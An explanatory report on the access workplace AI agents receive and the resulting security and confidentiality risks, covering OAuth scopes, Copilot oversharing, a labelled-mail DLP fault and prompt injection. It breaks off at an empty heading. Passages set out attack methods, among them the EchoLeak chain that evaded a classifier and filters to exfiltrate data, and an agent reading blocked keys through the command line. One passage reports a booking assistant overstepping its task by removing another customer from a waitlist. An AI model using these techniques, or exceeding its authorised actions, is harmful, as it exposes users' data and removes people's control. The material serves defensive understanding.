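# What workplace AI agents are given access to, and the security and confidentiality risks

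## What an office assistant is given access to, and how

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and using software tools, often over many steps. Employers use agents as office assistants to search files, sort mail, arrange meetings, post in company chat, change code and operate the software customers depend on. Each job requires access to an account or a system, and the extent of that access limits how much harm a mistake or an attack can do.

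*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. In its example, the user asks the agent to find mentions of an event in recent mail, summarize what happened and save the summary in a text file. This one request requires the ability to search a mailbox, open messages and write to storage. The number of tools for such work has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public code repositories that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and found that a rising share of them take actions.

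### Files, mail, messages, code and live systems

An assistant needs to read files to answer questions from company documents or compare two versions of a contract. It must also create files to write reports, and move, rename and perhaps delete what other people wrote to keep a project folder in order. Sharing a file, by changing its permissions or creating a download link, is a form of sending because it gives new readers access. Google Drive has a narrow permission called drive.file, which covers files the application itself created or opened, and a broad one called drive, which covers all the user's files. The Go programming language's documentation site, pkg.go.dev, advises requesting drive only when strictly necessary. A search assistant cannot work with drive.file, so it ends up with at least read access to everything the user has in Drive.

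The differences between powers are clearest in email. Nylas, which sells connections to mail and calendar accounts, matches permissions to tasks. An assistant that summarises an inbox needs to read mail but not to send or delete it. One that drafts replies needs to create drafts, which the user then sends. Gmail's permissions only partly follow this division. The permission for drafts, gmail.compose, also covers sending, so a user who wants an assistant that only drafts must trust the application not to send. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* lists full reading and sending under gmail.modify, the permission that lets an assistant label and file messages. The broadest permission adds permanent deletion. Read access alone is a considerable power, because a mailbox holds contracts, salary letters and password-reset messages from other services.

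Calendar access can be limited to free/busy information, which shows when a person is occupied but not the titles or guests of their meetings, according to Cronofy, a scheduling company. Full event details can disclose a planned merger, a dismissal or an illness. An assistant that can create events can also send information, because the invitation goes to every address on the guest list with whatever text the event contains.

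In company chat, an assistant reads channels to answer questions or summarise discussions, and posts to report progress or alert a team. One post can reach hundreds of people at once, and deleting it has no effect on those who have already read it. Google Chat's chat.bot permission, which Google classed as non-sensitive, lets an application both view chats and send messages. An assistant given this permission only so that it can read chats can therefore also post.

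Coding agents work in repositories, which store a program's source code and its history. The established way to draft a change there is a pull request, a proposed change that waits for a person to review and accept it. An agent that can merge its own changes can skip that review. Production systems are the running software and data that customers depend on. Finding the cause of an outage mostly requires reading logs and settings, while repairing it requires making changes. Google offers a read-only permission for viewing data across its cloud services, and a full one that also covers editing, configuring and deleting.

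Read access to code can become access to other systems, because code folders often hold the keys to them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recounts a November 2025 demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a web page that led Google's coding agent Antigravity to collect a user's cloud-service keys. The agent's file-reading tools were blocked from opening the file that held the keys, so the agent printed it through the command line, which had no such restriction.

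### Consent screens, scopes and tokens

Most office services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user allow an application to act on an account without giving it the password. The developer first registers the application and declares the scopes it needs, which are named permissions such as "read calendar" or "send mail". To connect an account, the user signs in to the service that holds it and sees a consent screen describing the scopes. If the user agrees, the service issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to its requests. The service checks the token each time and carries out the request if the scopes cover it. In many companies, an administrator can give or refuse this consent for everyone.

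A token works for whoever presents it. Okta's *Scopes for Google Calendar connector cards* describes each token as enabling its "bearer" to perform specific actions, so a thief who copies the token gets the same scopes as the application, without needing the user's password or the application's software.

Google tells developers to chothe narrowest scope that meets their needs, but the available scopes may still permit more than an application needs. Cronofy needs to create calendars for its customers, and the scope that allows this also allows it to delete calendars permanently. Because the consent screen lists this permission, Cronofy had to explain to worried users that its software contains no code that could delete a calendar. The screen accurately lists what the token permits, and anyone who stole the token could use all of those permissions, but users can't tell from the screen which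 ones the application will actually use.

Okta notes that an existing connection gains a new scope only when someone authorises the connection again. This gives developers who expect to add features a reason to request every scope they might need at the start.

Access tokens usually expire within about an hour. The service can also issue a refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to give consent each time. This can continue for weeks or months, until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it. An assistant that prepares a summary every morning before its user is awake needs a refresh token. Other systems use API keys, fixed strings that a developer copies into the application's settings and that often have no expiry date. Nylas warns that its application keys give access to every account connected to an application, and recommends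 keys tied to a single account or workspace instead. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that attackers can steal keys and tokens that organisations keep static, share among several agents or protect poorly.

### Connectors

A connector usually sits between the model and the service. It gives the model a list of tools, such as "list events" or "send message", receives the model's choice and uses the token to make the request. The list can be long; StackOne's commercial connector for Google Calendar offers 37 actions.

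Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools. Under Model Context Protocol (2026), the application that runs the agent makes requests on behalf of the account's owner, the connector accepts them, and an authorization server interacts with the user and issues the tokens. This is the OAuth arrangement with an agent in the application's place. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorization optional and told developers not to apply the procedure to connectors that run on the user's own computer and exchange data with the agent directly. Such a connector takes its credentials from the computer's environment, so it may run with whatever keys someone has stored on the machine, and no consent screen appears.

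A company that wants to keep an assistant from sending mail can instruct the model not to, switch off the sending tool in the connector, or issue a token without the sending scope. An instruction works only if the model follows it. Switching off the tool stops the agent as long as it has no other way to use the token, but someone who steals the token can send mail without going through the connector. Nylas therefore advises customers to enforce the limits through permissions, enable only the necessary tools, and treat instructions as an additional layer.

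### Acting as the user or under its own account

Scopes describe what an agent can do, and the account it uses determines which data it can act on. Under delegated access, the agent acts as a particular user and can reach what that user can reach, within the scopes of the token. This is attractive because the company has already decided what each employee may see, so a salesperson's assistant cannot open personnel files that the salesperson cannot. But the assistant also inherits any access the salesperson should have lost years ago, and can search through all of it in minutes. Its actions may appear in the logs as the employee's own.

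The alternative is an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent, with its own permissions and log entries. A company can give this account narrower permissions than any employee's and close it without locking anyone out. But when several people share the agent, its account may have permissions that some of them lack. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes an agent that installs security updates and has write access across company devices. An insider outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow the deletion, and the insider has destroyed records that he could not have deleted from his own account.

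Surapani and colleagues explain failures of this kind by separating authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether that request is allowed. A valid token establishes only who is making the request. The organisation that deployed the agent, the agent itself, and further agents it starts for parts of the work may all stand between the person who makes a request and the service that carries it out. The researchers believe a system should be able to establish, for each action, whose authority the agent is using and whether that person delegated it for this purpose.

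### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Programs had too much permission, or used their permission for the wrong person, long before AI agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for systems that guard data. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paper's main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have misused the privilege.

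Two other principles on their list apply to OAuth. The first is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. The second is that it should check every access to every object, and that designers should be sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check. Relying on a refresh token that a user approved last spring is much like reusing an old result. The service still checks that the token is valid, but nobody checks again whether the user would approve today's action.

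*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program came to misuse its legitimate permissions. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

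The compiler had the right to change the billing file, but the customer did not. Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Tymshare first let programs switch between two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are tickets that both identify a file and permit its use. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because customers had no such ticket.

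### Why agents strain both principles

Applying least privilege requires knowing what the job is. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed program to check. They consider a user who tells a browser agent to add a comment to issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, saying that the work is done. The smallest adequate grant would let the agent open that issue, write in the comment box and touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody can write this grant before the user makes the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the grant has to change, and by then the agent may already have read text from people the user does not know. Clearing the agent's memory and starting again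 would be safe but would lose the work so far.

Agents also take steps that nobody foresaw. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was meant to reserve gym classes. It altered the booking system to book beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. No attacker was involved. The assistant had access to a function that the task did not require and used it as a shortcut.

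Because an agent's steps aren't known beforehand, it is convenient to grant it access in advance to everything a task might need. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance reports that organisations often do this. Its examples are a calendar bot that can see everyone's meeting data instead of only the requesting user's, and a mail assistant that can write to any inbox. The guidance recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the second recommendation would rule out most mail assistants, because most work mailboxes contain some sensitive material.

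### Prompt injection and the three-part condition

The confused deputy problem is harder to prevent when the deputy is a language model. Hardy's compiler could distinguish a file name from a command, but an agent receives both its instructions and the content it reads as text. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, by placing instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them.

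*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by making the database treat form input strictly as data. A language model, however, predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it and has no built-in division between instructions and data. David C therefore describes models as "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks developers will probably never eliminate the weakness completely.

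Forbidding an agent to act on anything it reads would make it much less useful. An agent summarising an issue may find that it depends on a second one, and a good summary will cover both. Tool descriptions are also instructions from outside, and the agent has to follow them to use the tools. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an attack by who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, but agents have little reliable information about who wrote it.

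The newest models resist these attacks far better than their predecessors. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July 2026, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in "auto mode", where automatic checks replace most requests for the user's approval. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package includes an instruction to run an ordinary-looking download command before the tests, and the downloaded program steals the data. The Trajectory Labs test is strong evidence about the kinds of attack it included, but it covered coding agents, not office assistants, which read mail from anyone who has the user's address.

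Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an exit channel, meaning any way to send data outside its intended audience. This condition does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to reach the agent, or no way to get the data out.

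Office work tends to give an agent private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mailbox provides the first two, as Surapani and colleagues note, because strangers can send instructions to the inbox that the agent is authorised to read. Data can also leave without an email being sent, since any web request can carry data in its address, including a request to load an image. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agents could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could contain images from outside servers, and when the user opened a message, the request for the image could leak links to the user's files.

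A user can also assemble the combination by accident, for example by installing one connector for mail and another for the web. Ratings of individual scopes do not catch this. Google classifies the scopes for reading, composing and modifying mail as "restricted", but not gmail.send. On its own, permission to send mail is less risky because it gives the application no data it does not already have. But it gives an assistant that also reads files and web pages a way to send out what it has read.

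The condition covers only theft. An agent with no way to send data out can still delete a folder by following instructions in a stranger's message. In a later post, republished by Glama (2025), Willison welcomed a broader test, the Agents Rule of Two, because it also covers the power to change things. David C repeats a stricter rule of thumb from an online discussion in which Willison took part: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. Under that rule, an assistant would lose its powerful tools while it read mail from strangers.

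### An example: finding a meeting time

Suppose a user asks an assistant to schedule a half-hour meeting with two colleagues next week and send the invitation. The assistant has to find out when all three are free, choose a time, create an event and add the guests. According to Nylas, scheduling requires access to read the calendar and create events, but no access to mail.

Google lists 20 calendar scopes. The first step needs only calendar.events.freebusy, which shows availability on the calendars the user has access to. The second step requires creating events, and Google's *CalendarScopes* contains no scope that allows only that. The closest scope for a user's existing calendar is calendar.events.owned, which lets an assistant see, create, change and delete events on calendars the user owns. The smallest practical grant therefore includes reading and deleting events, which the task does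 not require. A general-purpose assistant might instead hold the full scopes for mail, files and calendars.

| | Minimal grant | Broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Scopes | calendar.events.freebusy, calendar.events.owned | mail.google.com, drive, calendar |
| Reading | Colleagues' busy times; details of events on the user's own calendars | All mail, all the user's files, every calendar the user can open |
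| Sending | Invitations, with any text, to any address | Also mail in the user's name, and shared files and calendars |
| Changing and deleting | Events on the user's own calendars | Also mail, files and whole calendars, with permanent deletion |

A thief with the minimal token could learn whom the user meets and when, cancel appointments and send false invitations, which could be serious for a lawyer or a chief executive. With the broad token, the thief could read years of correspondence, use the inbox to reset passwords on the user's other accounts, write to colleagues as the user, and then delete the messages that would have shown what happened.

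Even the minimal grant meets Willison's condition. The user's own events are private data. An outsider can put text in the calendar by sending an invitation, and Nylas warns that event descriptions and locations can contain malicious instructions. The assistant can send data out by inviting an outside address to a new event. However, the narrow grant limits the loss to the contents of the calendar.

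Two other designs keep the text of the user's appointments away from the assistant. In the first, the scope calendar.app.created lets an application make a secondary calendar and manage events only there. Combined with free/busy access, this is enough to arrange the meeting, but the user then has a second calendar to check. In the second, the application has no write access. In Cronofy's *Free/Busy Calendar Access Mode*, the event arrives as an invitation in the customer's inbox, and the customer accepts it. Microsoft's closest scopes are broader than Google's free/busy scope. An older version of Nylas's documentation gives Calendars.Read as the minimum for free/busy lookups through its service, and Calendars.ReadWrite for creating, changing or deleting a calendar.

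The narrow grants are not enough for requests that sound almost the same as the original one. "Find a time for everyone in yesterday's budget thread" requires reading mail. "Attach the latest draft" requires a file. "Move the meeting that Priya set up" concerns an event on a calendar that the user may not own. If a client replies by mail that Tuesday is impossible, an assistant that cannot see the reply cannot answer it. The user can fill some of these gaps by typing in the names or attaching the draft. The assistant can also attach the draft without broad access to Drive, because drive.file lets an application work with a single document. Reading mail requires much broader access, since gmail.readonly opens the whole mailbox even when the task concerns one thread.

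## Files: Microsoft 365 Copilot and documents shared too widely

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs and answers questions from a company's own files, mail and chats. It uses delegated access, so what it can find depends on what the person asking already has permission to open. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, put the number of paid licences at over 30 million, or about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base. This access can cause harm without an attacker, because the answer to an employee's ordinary question can draw on a file the company never meant them to see.

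### How Copilot finds a document

Most company files in Microsoft 365 are in SharePoint, where departments and project teams keep shared sites, or in OneDrive, which holds each employee's own files. When an employee asks Copilot what the company pays its contractors, Copilot searches Microsoft Graph, the service through which Microsoft's programs reach a company's data, and an index of that data. It adds the relevant passages to the question and sends both to a language model. After the model responds, Copilot consults the Graph and the index again before returning the answer to the program the employee is using.

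The index lets Copilot search by meaning as well as by exact words. It stores each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In Microsoft's example, a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, and the search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed". In the same way, the question about contractors could turn up a spreadsheet called "Day rates v4", even if the employee didn't know the file existed.

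One part of Copilot's index covers text-based files on SharePoint sites across the company. Another part is personal to each user and covers their mail and the documents they wrote, commented on or shared. Microsoft creates both automatically, and administrators cannot switch the indexing off. Since the company-wide part includes files that many employees are not allowed to open, Copilot checks the user's permissions and retrieves only what that user can already view. The model never receives the text of the other files, so this limit does not depend on the model following an instruction. Copilot consults work data by default for people with a paid Copilot licence, but users can turn this off with a button in the chat window.

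### How pay and layoff files come within reach

The permission check uses the permissions on record, even if nobody intended them. Microsoft calls oversharing, where files or sites are open to more employees than intended, one of the most common risks organisations face when deploying Copilot. Microsoft contributes to the problem by setting SharePoint's sharing options to the most permissive level by default.

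The broadest exposure comes from sharing a whole site with "Everyone except external users", a group built into Microsoft 365. If someone in personnel adds that group to a site so that all staff can read the holiday policy, the whole company may also be able to read the redundancy list that a colleague saves there a year later. Smaller groups can cause the same problem as they grow. A project group with access to a folder of legal advice may add dozens of members, who each gain access to the folder on joining. Folders can also have different permissions from the site that contains them, so restricting access to the site does not necessarily restrict access to the folder. Microsoft lists this mismatch, called broken inheritance, as a warning sign, along with sites that have no owner and sensitive files with weak protection.

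An employee can create a link that opens a file for anyone in the company, but the link alone does not make the file available to everyone's Copilot. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024) describes a test with a Word document about an invented camera, the Bunsen BX7. The tester shared the document through a company-wide link, signed in to a second account and asked Copilot about the camera. Copilot found nothing until the tester opened the link from the second account, after which it used the document in its answer. An old link to a salary spreadsheet is therefore a risk mainly through the people who have already opened it. They may have forgotten the file, but Copilot can still retrieve it for them if the link remains valid.

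Redmond says that before Copilot, many companies had years of accumulated files, abandoned sites and permissions that nobody managed, with security "through obscurity". There is less public evidence of what Copilot has exposed as a result than the warnings suggest. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comic sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and advises her to plan for her job ending in February. The sketch is fictional, but Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it. His statement includes no company names or numbers, and Zenity sells products for policing agents.

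Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey of security leaders by the software vendor CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential data. The survey did not measure how often files leak.

### How much access employees leave unused

The most detailed figures on excess access come from Oso, which makes software that restricts what agents may do, and Cyera, which sells data security, so both have a commercial interest in the problem. They analysed 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions over 90 days. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 96% of the permissions went unused and that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data.

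In Oso's 96% figure, a permission is one kind of action on one type of record, so a salesperson who may read 500 sales opportunities and reads only one has used that permission fully. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of files that employees left unopened. A separate measure, which counts individual records, is closer to the problem of overshared documents. By that measure, workers opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.

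Much of the unused access also belongs to people who never use the application. According to Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), only 4 in 100 workers took any action in most applications during the 90 days, while the others had working accounts but never opened the system. The active workers used 17% of their permissions. For an assistant that works in the programs its user opens every day, the 83% that active workers left unused is a better measure of excess access than the overall 96%.

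Unused access may still be necessary. Oso gives the example of a customer team of 200 people who can all see 50,000 customer records and open 4,000 of them in 90 days. Nobody can know in advance which customers will call, so removing access to the other 46,000 would stop people from doing their jobs. A 90-day window also misses work that happens once a year, such as closing the year's accounts.

The sample came from organisations that already invest in access and data security. Graham Neray, Oso's chief executive, concludes in *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that the average company is "almost certainly worse". This is plausible, but the data do not include less careful companies for comparison. The study also did not measure what agents do with the access they receive. It is good evidence that employees hold far more access than they use in a typical quarter, but weaker evidence about how much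 of that access a company could safely remove.

### Do agents only inherit existing risk?

Some security writers see Copilot's exposures as an old problem that has become visible. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. The way Copilot works supports the claim that the risks already existed. Installing it changes no permissions, so an employee who learns of a layoff plan from Copilot could have opened the same file before it was installed. Removing Copilot would leave the file just as open. On this view, the company should correct the permissions, as it should have done anyway.

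The usual reply is that the effort of searching used to protect badly secured files. Bargury told John that designers of business systems assumed enough friction would deter curious people, whereas agents "don't get frustrated or tired". Neray similarly argues in Oso's *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are* that companies tolerated excess access because employees are slow, use judgment and do not want to lose their jobs, so cleaning it up was never worth the cost.

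Both sides accept that the permissions were wrong before the agent was introduced. They disagree about whether the risk includes how easily someone can find a file, and it surely does. A layoff plan that 5,000 people have permission to open is much more likely to leak if a routine question can bring it up than if nobody can find it. With Copilot, employees can also come across confidential files without meaning to pry. An employee who searches folders for colleagues' salaries knows this is prying and may worry about leaving traces. Brenda only wanted help with her goals, so fear of being caught would not have stopped her.

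The reply can go too far, however, because SharePoint had a search box long before Copilot, and an employee who typed "salaries" into it could find an overshared spreadsheet. EPC Group, a consultancy, describes the change as one of degree, since users of ordinary search had to guess what to search for, while Copilot summarises what they can reach. Oso compares a human team that opens 9% of records with an agent that opens 100% in seconds, but notes that this is an illustration, not a finding. Copilot retrieves material relevant to a question and does not read everything its user may open. Even so, switching it on makes a company's existing permission mistakes more likely to cause harm.

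### The confidential mail fault of early 2026

Some companies want to keep Copilot from using certain material even when the user is allowed to read it. Microsoft lets them do this by combining sensitivity labels with data loss prevention (DLP) rules. A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on a file or message. DLP rules restrict what people and software may do with sensitive data. For example, a DLP rule can stop Copilot from processing any message or document labeled "Confidential".

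In early 2026 this protection failed for two mail folders, Sent Items and Drafts. Copilot Chat summarised messages in them even though the messages were labelled confidential and the user's company had set a rule to block this. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue". Other folders appear to have been unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) points out that a sent message presumably includes its whole thread, with mail from other people.

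The fault dates from 21 January at the latest. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) gives that as the day customers first reported it, but The Stack found it unclear whether Microsoft's date referred to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. According to its log, it identified the cause and began deploying a patch within three hours of recording the problem. The alert described the problem only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and it attracted little notice until the news site BleepingComputer reported on it two weeks later. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some of the affected users. A day later the fix had still not reached every affected system, and Microsoft expected to finish by 24 February, when its next update was due. It later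 told The Stack that it had deployed a configuration update worldwide for enterprise customers.

Microsoft did not disclose in its public incident notices when the defect entered the software, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot processed, as TechInformed noted. The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations but received no answer before publication. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros called for a post-incident report explaining whether the flaw had always existed or a change had introduced it.

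Microsoft said in a statement sent after The Stack's article appeared that the fault gave nobody access to "information they weren't already authorized to see". Taken literally, this is probably true, because the user had written the messages and they were in the user's own folders. No outsider was involved, unlike in EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that researchers made public in June 2025.

But ordinary permissions already keep a message from people who may not read it. The Copilot DLP rule that failed matters only when the user may read a message and the company still does not want the assistant to process it, so the user's own authorisation does not settle whether Copilot may process it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes the same objection, arguing that the issue was whether the AI was authorised, and that it was not.

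A company can have good reasons for such a rule. A law firm may have promised a client that no AI system will process the client's papers. An employee may also forget where the facts in a summary came from and paste it into a report for people who could never have opened the original message. Microsoft partly acknowledged the problem when it added in its statement that Copilot is meant to exclude protected content. It also claimed there that data protection policies "remained intact". That can only mean that the settings stayed in place, because Microsoft acknowledged in an advisory quoted by Windows Central that Copilot was summarising labelled mail despite a configured policy.

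There is no public evidence that the fault led to a leak, and the direct harm may have been small. The fault was also hard for customers to notice, which is more troubling. The writer at Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, a specialist in these controls, learned that it had affected his own organisation only from a reader's comment. By the time he tested the rule with a labelled message about an invented project, the fix had arrived and Copilot did not disclose the contents.

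### Remedies and their limits

The quickest remedy is to hide sites from Copilot. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery keeps a site's files out of Copilot's answers and company-wide search, but it leaves permissions unchanged, so an employee who should never have had access can still open a file through a link or by browsing to it. In effect it restores the friction that Bargury described, including for staff who need a file and have to know where it is. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) recommends applying the restriction to every doubtful site before a wide launch, and warns that site administrators can switch it off. The restriction works only on whole sites, and EPC Group says a change can take over a week to reach Copilot on sites with more than 500,000 items.

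Restricted Access Control, another Microsoft setting, lets only a group named by an administrator open a site's files. Everyone else loses access to the site, even people who already had permission or a link. This comes closer to least privilege, but somebody has to know who needs the site, and anyone left out of the group by mistake can't open files they need.

A general clean-up goes further and takes longer. Administrators can make links to named people the default, disable company-wide links on sensitive sites, set expiry dates and ask site owners to confirm who should have access. They can also archive inactive sites, so that neither employees nor Copilot can open the contents until someone reactivates the site. Microsoft supplies reports to help find the worst cases, but those on sharing activity cover only the past 28 days, so administrators need a separate snapshot of current permissions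 to find older links. The work also has to be repeated because, as Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* warns, oversharing returns as staff create new files, join groups and share more links.

Labels can protect a single confidential file on a site that is otherwise useful to Copilot. They depend on authors recognising and marking sensitive material, so a rule based on the Confidential label will miss an unmarked salary list. They also depend on Microsoft's software applying the rule, which it failed to do in January and February 2026. A stricter kind of label limits who can open the document, even after someone emails it outside the company.

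Each of these measures also makes Copilot less useful, because it can answer few questions about a company's business without access to the company's documents. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros suggests starting with a few licences and tight restrictions, then opening sites when there is evidence of a business need. This delays some of the benefit the company is paying for, but it lowers the risk of employees reading something confidential, such as a salary list, which can't be undone.

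## E-mail and calendar invitations: outside messages that steer the assistant

Anyone with an employee's email address can put text in that person's inbox and often their calendar. *No, You Aren’t Being Invited to Win a New Car*, from the security company Tenable, describes how spammers sent invitations containing malicious links, and calendar programs automatically added the events to people's schedules. Tenable pointed out that the calendars were working as intended, so this was not a vulnerability. An assistant that reads the calendar may follow instructions in an event that a person could ignore. Unlike the Copilot exposures described so far, which began with mistakes inside the company, these attacks begin with someone who has no account there.

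### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that it could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. It named the attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Goldman (2025) broke the news on 11 June in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calling it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent. "Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open the message or follow a link, though in this case they do have to use Copilot. In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent mail or find information about a project.

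The email contained only text, with no attachment or malware, so an ordinary spam filter had little reason to stop it. Microsoft's defence against prompt injection was a classifier, a program trained to recognise such attacks and keep them away from Copilot's model. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Aim Labs got past the classifier by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Once past it, the email could direct the assistant. Such a message is hard to tell from real business mail, which is full of requests to its recipient. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks for training such classifiers.

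Copilot then had to retrieve the message. Its index matches questions to texts by meaning, so an email on one subject would be retrieved only for questions close to that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long message covering several common office topics, and found that Copilot retrieved it for a range of questions. Copilot's permission check did not block the message, because employees may open their own mail. The model therefore received the stranger's text alongside internal documents. Reddy and Gujral count this as a breach of least privilege, because answering the employee's question did not require giving an outsider's email any influence over those documents.

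The model then followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the rest of the material. Aim Labs calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. In Hardy's terms, the model was a confused deputy. Willison (2025), commenting on Aim Labs' report in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, saw no need for a new term. He had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products, and he seems right that the weakness was old. The attack was new in that it worked on a major office product without the user having to point the assistant at a malicious file.

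At this point the stolen information was still inside Copilot's answer. Copilot could not send mail by itself, so Aim Labs's email led it to write a link to the attacker's server with the information added to the address. The server would record that address when anyone opened the link. Microsoft had anticipated this and removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them, so the attacker's link reached the employee's screen.

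An employee has to click a link, but a browser loads images automatically. Aim Labs had Copilot write the address as that of an image, again in a form the filter missed. The next defence was a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but many of Microsoft's own sites were, including a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that service, which passed the information to the attacker. Aim Labs had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

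Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee. In the email, the attacker asked the recipient not to mention the message, citing compliance, and Copilot did not name it as a source. Reddy and Gujral say that the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

The attack could take any information in Copilot's context when it answered, including the conversation so far, the files and messages retrieved for the question, and basic details such as the user's and organisation's names. A single answer would not have exposed a whole mailbox, but the more files an employee could open without needing them, the more an outsider could have obtained.

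#### Severity and repair

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on CVSS, the standard ten-point severity scale for software flaws. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces a lower score of 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Even the lower score is for an easy attack that works over the internet, needs no account or user action, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality. That score includes no effect on the accuracy or availability of data.

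Microsoft started repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone used it outside research. Outsiders can't check this independently, because the attack was designed to leave so little trace that victims would have had few reasons to complain.

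As far as Aim Labs knew, customers had no administrator setting that would have stopped the attack. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress this, but the way the attack worked supports the claim, because every defence that failed was part of Microsoft's software.

### SearchLeak: did the weakness return?

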